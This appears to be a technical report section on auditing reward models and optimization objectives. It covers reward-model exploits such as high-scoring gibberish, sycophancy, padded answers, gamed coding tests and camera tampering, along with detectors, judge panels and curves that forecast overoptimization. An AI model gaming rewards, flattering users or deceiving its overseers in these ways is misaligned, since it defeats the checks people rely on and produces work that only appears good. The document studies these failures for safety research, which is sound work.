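| Descriptions of biases | Scores | Features described in words | A judge prefers text without the feature | Triple spaces, invented quotations |

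TOMPA has low requirements, but nothing in its reward stops the policy from learning to write tokens that turn into a good answer. Somebody therefore has to look at the results to confirm that they are gibberish.

### What a find is worth

Any of these finds proves that the reward model has an error. Whether the error matters depends on whether a policy trained on that reward model would ever reach it. Developers usually train a policy to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best policy for this combined objective gives each response y a probability proportional to

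π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

A bad response b therefore becomes more likely than a good answer g when

R(b) − R(g) > β · ( log π₀(g) − log π₀(b) ).

TOMPA's gibberish scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. Suppose a 2,048-token piece of gibberish is 20,000 nats less likely than a good answer under the starting policy, or about 10 nats per token. Optimization then makes the gibberish more likely than the good answer only if β is below 0.0013. A fluent failure that scores 2 points more than the good answer but is only 20 nats less likely overtakes it once β is below 0.1, so it becomes a problem under far weaker optimization despite its smaller reward advantage.

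A policy also has to produce a bad response before training can reinforce it. TOMPA found such responses only by scrambling the vocabulary. When Bukharin and colleagues over-optimized ordinary policies in a simulated test, the responses were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found, because text with those biases is so unlike what it normally writes.

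Strong optimization takes policies far from normal answers, even when nobody intends an attack. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, which had resisted the gradient search, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Since that sentence makes no mathematical claim, it contains no error for the reward model to detect.

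The policy was probably too weak to solve many of these problems under any reward, so the low accuracy is not all due to the reward model. The empty answer is still a clear degenerate optimum. It is also grammatical, so the experiment shows that the policy stopped giving useful answers but remained fluent. Adv-RM is better evidence that a policy can stop writing fluently, because its policy began as an ordinary language model and learned to write nonsense without any scrambling. However, a second reward model pushed it in that direction.

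The Skywork run also shows why testing a reward model on ordinary text is not enough. Rewording ordinary solutions usually changed the larger Skywork model's reward by less than 0.1. But when Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems, the small model's average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from style.

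An auditor with limited time should first fix cases where the reward model overrates fluent text. High-scoring gibberish matters more when training has little or no KL penalty, or when the deployed optimizer searches directly for high scores instead of starting from a language model's typical outputs.

### Retraining on the finds

The obvious repair is to add the bad responses to the training data, labelled as rejected. Bukharin and colleagues paired each attacking response with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They trained a new reward model from scratch on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

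Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In the simulated test, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. Accuracy on the original RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

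Pathmanathan and Huang generated failures from the 5% of their training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. Adding these failures increased the Helpful–Harmless dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. They then tested the retrained reward models on text with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than before retraining, although the result for capital letters was slightly worse. The search had not directly targeted any of these changes, so the repair generalised to some extent. Accuracy on unchanged text fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful–Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs for each dataset, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

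Neither result shows that the repaired models would withstand a different kind of search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which covers search engines' ranking models as well as reward models, finds that current adversarial training often fails to generalise from one attack to another. Zhang and colleagues leave training on TOMPA's gibberish to future work. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains the reward model against an opponent that keeps producing new mistakes, because a fixed set soon becomes outdated as the models being checked improve.

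## Deciding whether a high-scoring solution is harmful

A surprising high-scoring solution may be a discovery or may be harmful, and its score doesn't show which. AlphaEvolve produced both exploits and real discoveries, and mathematicians needed knowledge that wasn't built into the grader to tell them apart.

An auditor needs a second source of judgement for every high-scoring solution the search finds. This can be another scorer, a detector trained on exploits, a person, or the system that stated the goal. Any of these can fail, often on the same outcomes as the objective.

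### Asking another scorer

The cheapest way to get a second opinion is to ask another AI model, perhaps a stronger one or one from a different developer. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

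Models from the same developer shared more errors, so a judge from another developer is somewhat better. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, called a decision model.

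Kim and colleagues also had single models grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions that it got wrong. In an audit, such a judge could approve a harmful outcome because it shares the objective's error, and it could reject a discovery that it isn't capable enough to recognize.

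Exact checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, avoid this problem but exist for only some tasks. Without them, it can be hard to know which judge to believe. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared how two learned judges from different model families ranked responses. The correlation between the rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended slightly toward opposite orders.

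### When a panel of judges agrees

An auditor can also use a panel of judges and treat disagreement as a warning. Afrin and Shihab show what this can detect. Suppose judge j gives a response of true quality q the score

q + c + uⱼ,

where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is that judge's own error. If these errors are independent and there are J judges, then

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

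expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's average. It doesn't depend on c at all. Two panels of four judges illustrate the problem:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The panels are about equally unreliable, but the judges on one disagree with each other twenty times as much as the judges on the other. Even better statistics can't detect an error that all the judges share from their scores alone. If the true quality of a response were lower by some amount and the shared error were higher by the same amount, every judge would give exactly the same score. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence.

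Shared errors also make a panel smaller than it looks. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, the panel is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict less than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

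When several judges score solutions, optimization exploits the errors they share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built panels of five reward models. Panels whose members were trained separately from the start worked best. When these panels chose among sampled summaries, a larger reward model preferred their choices to the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model's choices. But reinforcement learning also produced changes that all the panel members favoured. About half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and included fewer numbers.

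Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members may extend the same pattern in the wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with a panel of language models as evaluators. Late in training, the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

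Disagreement is therefore a good reason to inspect a find, but agreement is weak evidence that an unusual outcome is safe.

### A detector trained on exploits

A reward model computes thousands of numbers before it reduces them to one score. Those numbers may differ between a good answer and an exploit even when the two get similar scores. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on them.

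The method keeps the reward model fixed and trains two other models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high rewards without being detected. The Auditor is a small neural network that reads the 4,096 internal activations from which the reward model calculates its final score, and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine.

The Hacker's reward is

R + 0.5 log A,

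where R is the reward model's score. A response costs the Hacker 0.05 points if the Auditor thinks it is 90% likely to be genuine, and 1.15 points if the figure is 10%. The Hacker also pays a KL penalty for moving away from ordinary language.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are responses that people preferred in the reward model's training data, which Beigi and colleagues also checked with a separate measure for each task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses are simply good, and labelling them as exploits would mislead the Auditor. The method therefore gives each Hacker response a suspicion score:

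S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the reward of the Hacker's response exceeds that of the preferred response, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the activations for the Hacker's response differ from those for the rejected response in the same direction as the activations for the preferred response do. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

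Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one scores 3 and the Hacker's response scores 7, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the Hacker may just have written a better answer. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, because the reward has risen for reasons largely unrelated to what people preferred. The Auditor trains on the suspicious responses.

The two models take turns training. For the first 200 steps, the Hacker gets five updates for each Auditor update. After that, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is evading it, which stops either model from getting too far ahead. The Auditor also keeps training on a store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits that it failed to detect, so that it doesn't forget them.

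#### How well the Auditor works

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), padding summaries, and gaming the visible tests in coding tasks. They then compared three judges on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards:

| Judge | Average score for genuine responses | Average score for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
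| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The genuine responses came from the same collection as the Auditor's genuine training examples, so part of the gap may reflect where a response came from rather than whether it was an exploit.

A more demanding test is whether the Auditor recognises kinds of exploit that it hasn't trained on. This can be measured by the AUC, the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.82 when training and testing used the same kind of exploit. It was 0.75 to 0.77 when the Auditor trained on sycophancy and was tested on padding, or the reverse. When only the training or only the test involved coding exploits, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.62. The detector is therefore weakest on new kinds of exploit, which are what an audit search is most useful for finding.

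The Auditor can also reduce exploitation during training by lowering the reward for responses it flags as likely exploits. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of gamed coding solutions from 3.8% to 56.9%. The rate was 40.6% when several reward models were averaged, 32.3% when the reward model was retrained on the Hacker's exploits, and 18.4% when the Auditor was used. The model trained with the Auditor also solved slightly more problems correctly than any of the others.

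The method requires access to the reward model's activations. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that it may miss failures that align with people's stated preferences or come from mistakes in the preference data. For example, if people consistently preferred confident nonsense, the Auditor could learn to treat it as genuine.

### False alarms

A detector's error rates don't by themselves reveal how often its warnings are right. That also depends on how many of the finds are harmful. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 6.8% and a false negative rate of 8.6%. Suppose this means that the Auditor flags 6.8% of harmless finds and misses 8.6% of harmful ones. For 1,000 finds, the expected results are:

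| Harmful finds | Harmful finds flagged | Harmless finds flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 457 | 34 | 93% |
| 100 | 91 | 61 | 60% |
| 10 | 9 | 67 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 68 | 1% |

When ten finds are harmful, someone who investigates all 76 flags will mostly see harmless solutions. They may start to ignore the warnings, or throw away discoveries along with the exploits.

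A second detector with the same error rates could help if its errors were independent of the first's. Rechecking the 76 flagged solutions would then leave about eight harmful ones and five false alarms. If both detectors made the same mistakes, all 67 false alarms would remain.

The error rates may also be too optimistic. A detector with these rates correctly orders every pair of an unflagged genuine response and a flagged exploit, and these are 93.2% × 91.4%, or about 85%, of all pairs. Its AUC on the same data would therefore be at least 0.85. The reported AUC for sycophancy is 0.82, so the error rates and the AUC can't both come from the same set of responses.

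Harmful solutions can make up most of the high-scoring ones a search finds. Nearly all of BenchJack's high scores were degenerate by design. Among the high-reward coding responses that Beigi and colleagues plotted, 303 were exploits and only two were genuine. At the error rates reported for coding, the Auditor would clear about 16 of those exploits along with the two genuine responses. Nearly every flag would be correct, but most of the cleared responses would be exploits. Anyone auditing a set like this should check the cleared responses too.

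### When people can't follow the outcome

People can notice failures that automated judges miss, as they did in the attacks on one of the Nemotron reward models. But those attacks produced text that anyone could read. A plan for running a power station or designing a drug may be far harder to assess.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. It predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions and searches for the sequence whose video people would rate best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. Extra cameras and more attentive viewers would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them too.

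Christiano and colleagues propose asking the system whether the diamond is still there. The system must have represented the tampering in some way, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. A truthful "no" is enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understands how the diamond disappeared.

Training a system to answer truthfully is difficult because people can check its answers only in situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues contrast a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out, with a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label the training examples correctly, both give the same answers during training. They differ only when the video fools people, which is when a truthful answer matters most. If people mislabel training examples, training favours the human simulator,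 because it reproduces their mistakes.

#### What an honest system can leave out

A truthful system may still omit harms that the auditor doesn't ask about. If the auditor asks whether the one-patient schedule keeps waits short for treated patients, the clinic's system could truthfully say yes. Once the search has found this schedule, the auditor can ask a broader question about it: "How would this outcome differ, for everyone affected, from what would happen without you?" An honest and well-informed system would mention the three patients who went home untreated, even though the auditor never suggested that possibility.

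For a complicated plan, a complete answer could list thousands of differences. The system would have to select the important ones, and it could choose wrongly if it misunderstands what people value. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking about each affected group separately, or asking which differences the affected people would most likely object to.

The system's knowledge is another limit. The diamond argument works because tampering changes what the camera shows. If a guard gets hurt out of sight, the video may not change, so the system could predict the video perfectly without representing the injury. The clinic's scheduling software has no information about what happens to patients after they leave. An auditor therefore has to distinguish "no, nobody gets hurt" from "I have no evidence that anybody gets hurt", and should ask what information supports each answer.

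Another AI system can help find the right questions to ask about a solution. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. If one system defends the one-patient schedule, its opponent can win by pointing out the untreated patients. The judge then has to check only that fact, not the whole plan.

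Debate still requires a judge who can assess the deciding fact. It also can't reveal a harm that neither system can identify, and two copies of the same model will probably miss the same harms.

### Grading the harm

Some harmful solutions matter much more than others, so an auditor needs a way to compare them. The best possible outcome is a poor reference point because an outcome can fall far short of it and still help people. The worst possible outcome doesn't work well either, since it is what a malicious system would aim for, and the usual concern is a system that causes harm as a side effect of pursuing the wrong goal.

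Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two other reference points. Baseline value, V₀, is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, the events follow the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, and they are independent of what people want. If an agent's expected value is V, its performance is catastrophic to degree η (a number from 0 to 1) when

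V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

If V lies between the two reference points, the largest η that satisfies this is

η = (V₀ − V) / (V₀ − V⊥).

The scale measures how much of the existing and expected benefit the agent destroys. In one example, a state moves around a 48 × 48 grid with one location people want to be near and another they want to avoid. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from starting in a good position and the rest from improvements people would make without the agent. Orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected value of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

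A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than they would have been without the robot, so its performance is below the baseline. But it destroys only a tiny part of what people value, so η is close to zero.

Marklund and colleagues describe a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city and wants an AI to help. The game world is a grid of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. Very short programs can describe a world of random blocks or a world of only air. Neither would contain the city, because describing its buildings and parks takes a much longer program. Falling from baseline to orthogonal value therefore means losing essentially everything the player has built. If the player is terrified of spiders, a malicious agent could do even worse by building a city where every building looks like a giant spider, but a simple program is very unlikely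 to produce that by accident.

The definition applies to an agent's expected performance, which the designer estimates before deployment. Using it to grade a single solution extends the definition and ignores how likely a deployed system is to produce that outcome. This grading also requires an estimate of the intended value, so it can't replace the other sources of judgement.

For the clinic, suppose value is the number of patients who receive their full treatment. Without the software, the doctor would treat all four, so baseline value is 4. Suppose also that a schedule unrelated to patients' needs would successfully treat nobody, so orthogonal value is 0. The finds then have these grades:

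| Schedule | Patients fully treated | η |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, longest first | 4 | 0 |
| Leaves out the patient who needs an hour | 3 | 0.25 |
| Treats one patient | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gives everyone one minute | 0 | 1 |

Treating the longest cases first is the slowest way to treat everybody, but it does no harm by this count. However, the count is only a proxy for patients' welfare. If the patient who needs an hour has a life-threatening illness, a grade of 0.25 badly understates the harm of leaving them out.

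## Predicting a stronger search from measured results

An audit search usually stops when the budget runs out, and the system that later pursues the objective may optimize much harder. Auditors would therefore like to extrapolate from what they measured. Researchers have tried to do this by extending the curve that relates reward to optimization, extending the tail of the proxy scores, forecasting how often a known bad behaviour will occur, and simulating a training run. These methods predict different things, and not all of them predict harm.

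### Extending a reward curve

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimized language models against these proxies and recorded how the average gold reward changed. They measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. Two formulas fitted their results:

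best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a determines how much early optimization helps, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. Both depend on the proxy, so an auditor has to estimate them from measurements.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.1. The intended value then peaks at d = 5, and at d = 10 it is back where it started. Now suppose an auditor who has only measured small values of d estimates b as 0.05. The two curves look like this:

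| d | KL (nats) | Samples needed, at least | Actual value (b = 0.1) | Predicted value (b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.10 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | 5.00 |

The auditor predicts that the peak is at d = 10, where all the benefit has actually disappeared. The mistake is easy to make because the curves differ by only 0.05 at d = 1. If the gold scores of single outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the auditor needs about 2,500 judged outputs to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.02. The auditor also has to estimate a from the same data.

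For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so errors in b matter even more. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about d = 2.7. An auditor who estimates b as 0.25 predicts a peak at about d = 20 with a gold reward of 5, but the actual gold reward there is −10.

#### How well the curves extrapolated

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the search up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because nobody could have adjusted the formula to match the new results. But 10 nats is only d = 3.2, so the test doesn't reach the peak in the example above.

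The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which allowed predictions for reward models of other sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This is mildly encouraging for an auditor who tests with a smaller policy than the one developers will deploy, though it rests on only two policy sizes.

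An auditor can't use a and b from a best-of-n search to predict a reinforcement learning run, because reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also before the same amount of damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, but they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

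The choice of formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a parabola in d fitted about as well. Two such curves can agree closely in the measured range and diverge soon beyond it. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at d = 7.4. A parabola that matches it at d = 1 and d = 3 stays within 0.15 of it between those points, but reaches zero at d = 4.6.

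Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh data during optimization. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts a gold reward higher by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. They left testing this prediction to future work.

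Gao and colleagues warned that more capable policies might manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the formulas could then break down. This is probably the most important limit on these curves, since the policies in the experiments weren't capable enough to do so. The gold standard was also another reward model, so the curves leave out any difference between its scores and what people actually want.

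### Curves with other shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward may change as optimization against a proxy increases: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so the paper describes each output by its proxy percentile u, from 0 to 1. The percentile of the best of n samples has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The average true reward at each n then depends only on how true reward varies with u.

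They use this to derive a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. If this were always true, an auditor who saw the reward fall and then start to rise could conclude that further optimization would only raise it.

The theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose an output has a true value of 1 if its proxy score is in the bottom 20%, or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and a true value of 0 otherwise. The average true value of the best of n samples is

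0.2ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

| n | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |

The value falls, rises and falls again. An auditor who stopped at 50 samples and relied on the theorem would approve an objective that becomes nearly worthless at 5,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true value, plotted against the proxy percentile, changes direction at most once. But the auditor can't check this for outputs that score higher than anything the search has found.

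The approach is more dependable within the range of the samples. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores to calculate the n at which the average true reward stops improving. To test the effect of stopping in time, they used a proxy that they had deliberately made wrong about its highest-scoring responses. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, a tuned, less greedy version of best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version from about 50 samples onwards.

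The share of outputs that a proxy misjudges roughly determines how strong a search must be to return one. If the proxy misjudges only its top-scoring 0.1% of outputs, a best-of-50 search returns one of them about 5% of the time, and a best-of-1,000 search about 63% of the time. An auditor who has judged a few hundred randomly sampled outputs may not have seen any.

### A ceiling from the amount of preference data

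Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each response is a candidate answer with probability p. People or a gold reward model compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing their rewards, and a policy uses the results to pick better responses. If the policy may move at most K nats from its starting distribution, its average gain in gold reward is at most

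σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof combines two limits. The limit from K applies even to a policy chosen with full knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy's choices don't depend on reward, so its rewards follow a normal distribution. Very high rewards are exponentially rare, and a policy can't concentrate on them without increasing its KL divergence from the starting policy. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimizes this bound gives σ√(2K).

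The number of comparisons, M, limits the expected reward however far the policy moves. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and choosing any other response gives an average reward because nothing has been learned about it. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for a particular prompt. The policy can do no better than choose the best of these, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

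For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second limit is 4.17σ, and moving further than about 8.7 nats can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.69σ. The value of p is hard to know, since it stands for how well preferences about one prompt carry over to others. Setting p to 1 gives a safer ceiling of 5.16σ for 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when K and the amount of data are large, a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of at least about 71% of the bound.

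#### The experiment with a larger gold model

The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard. The proxies were Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained proxy was used for best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The result recorded for each proxy was the highest average gold reward at any n.

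The law predicts that this peak should grow with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless preferences, a curve of this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M and 80.3% for one in √M. Across all three proxy sizes, the predicted form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation with noiseless preferences. For the two smaller proxies, it explained about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Reweighting the sampled responses by their proxy scores, instead of picking the best one, gave similar results. The test doesn't cover reinforcement learning because it didn't involve training any policies.

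A curve in log M, without the square root, did nearly as well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% with noiseless labels and did slightly better than the predicted form with noisy ones. The difference matters outside the measured range. If both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square-root form predicts that another thousandfold increase in data will bring a further gain 0.85 times as large as the gain between those two points. The log M form predicts a gain 1.11 times as large.

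The bound limits how much optimization can help, but not how much it can hurt. In the construction that nearly attains it, each response's proxy score equals its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so further optimization never lowers the average outcome. A real proxy can have much worse errors, and a bell curve assigns almost no probability to a catastrophic outcome.

An auditor can still use the bound to check claims of improvement without judging any outputs. If a developer's reward model, on the same scale as the gold reward, shows an average gain of 6σ from 300,000 comparisons, then at least 0.84σ of that gain must be error, provided that true rewards follow a bell curve.

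### Extending the tail of the scores

An auditor who has drawn a thousand samples may want to know what the best of a million would score. That score depends on the shape of the score distribution near the top, where only a few of the thousand samples fall. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) assume that this upper tail follows a bell curve, even if the rest of the distribution doesn't.

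Their method fits the bell curve to the highest-scoring samples, such as the top 10%. The cutoff for the top 10% of a standard bell curve is z = 1.28. If the underlying curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the scores above the cutoff should have

mean = μ + σλ and variance = σ²(1 + zλ − λ²),

where λ is the average of a standard bell curve above z, or 1.755 for the top 10%. The auditor calculates the actual mean and variance of the top scores and solves for μ and σ. The predicted best score is then μ + σE(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve.

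Suppose the top 100 of 1,000 samples have a mean of 7.01 and a variance of 0.68. Solving the equations gives μ ≈ 3.5 and σ ≈ 2. E(n) is 3.24 for a thousand samples and 4.86 for a million, so the method predicts a best score of 10.0 after a thousand samples and 13.2 after a million. If the measured variance is 20% too high, which is an ordinary error for a sample of 100, the prediction for a million samples rises by about 0.6.

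Li and colleagues prove that the prediction error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples and grows very slowly with n, as long as the tail is a bell curve. They examined the tails of the scores that a Skywork reward model gave to a small Llama model's partial answers to competition problems. In two detailed examples with 5,000 samples each, a bell curve explained 99.6% and 99.9% of the variation in the top 20% of scores, compared with 98.5% and 97.1% for a curve fitted to all the samples. This supports the assumption for outputs as rare as about one in 5,000, but not for outputs that appear only once in a million draws.

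Their main experiments use the predictions to direct a search. The search generates several partial answers, samples some completions of each, predicts which partial answer has the highest potential, and uses the remaining samples to complete it. With 1,000 samples per problem, the small Llama model reached a total reward of 120.2 on 30 competition problems, compared with 92.9 for best-of-n. With 500 samples, choosing by predicted tail gave 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing by average score, so the predictions were good enough to rank partial answers. An auditor could use the same search to find high-scoring outputs with fewer samples.

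The method predicts only proxy scores, so it doesn't show whether the outputs with those scores are good. In the example, it implies that about one draw in 94,000 scores above 12. If the auditor already knows of a harmful output that scores 12, this rate gives a rough estimate of how long ordinary sampling would take to find an output that scores higher.

The prediction also holds only for the process that produced the samples. A tail fitted to an ordinary language model's responses would miss the scrambled gibberish that earned such high rewards from another Skywork model, because the ordinary model almost never writes it. It would also miss an exploit that sets a grader's score directly to its maximum, because the exploit doesn't lie on the smooth tail of honest attempts.

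### Forecasting a rare behaviour

An auditor who can name the harmful behaviour can forecast more directly from its probability. Suppose a sampled output exploits the grader with probability p, and the exploit always outscores everything else. Best-of-n then returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.1% with a thousand samples and 63% with a million. But an auditor who draws only a thousand samples will almost certainly see no exploits and have nothing from which to estimate p.

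In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring probabilities instead of waiting for failures. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour being tested for. Even a tiny probability can be measured, because a language model assigns a probability to any specific text. The auditor can therefore compute how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer, even if it never wrote it.

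The highest elicitation probabilities then turn out to grow in a regular way with the number of queries. The method converts each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper tail of a distribution tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three shapes. The method assumes that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel shape, for which high scores satisfy

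log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ c − sψ,

where c and s are constants. The method estimates them from the ten highest scores in the test. It then finds the score that only one query in n should exceed, and converts it back to a probability.

The pattern is simpler in powers of ten. Suppose the test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase:

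| Queries | Exponent | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

A thousand queries that each produced a harmless response can support a forecast that a set of a million queries will include one that produces a harmful response about 6% of the time.

#### Accuracy of the forecasts

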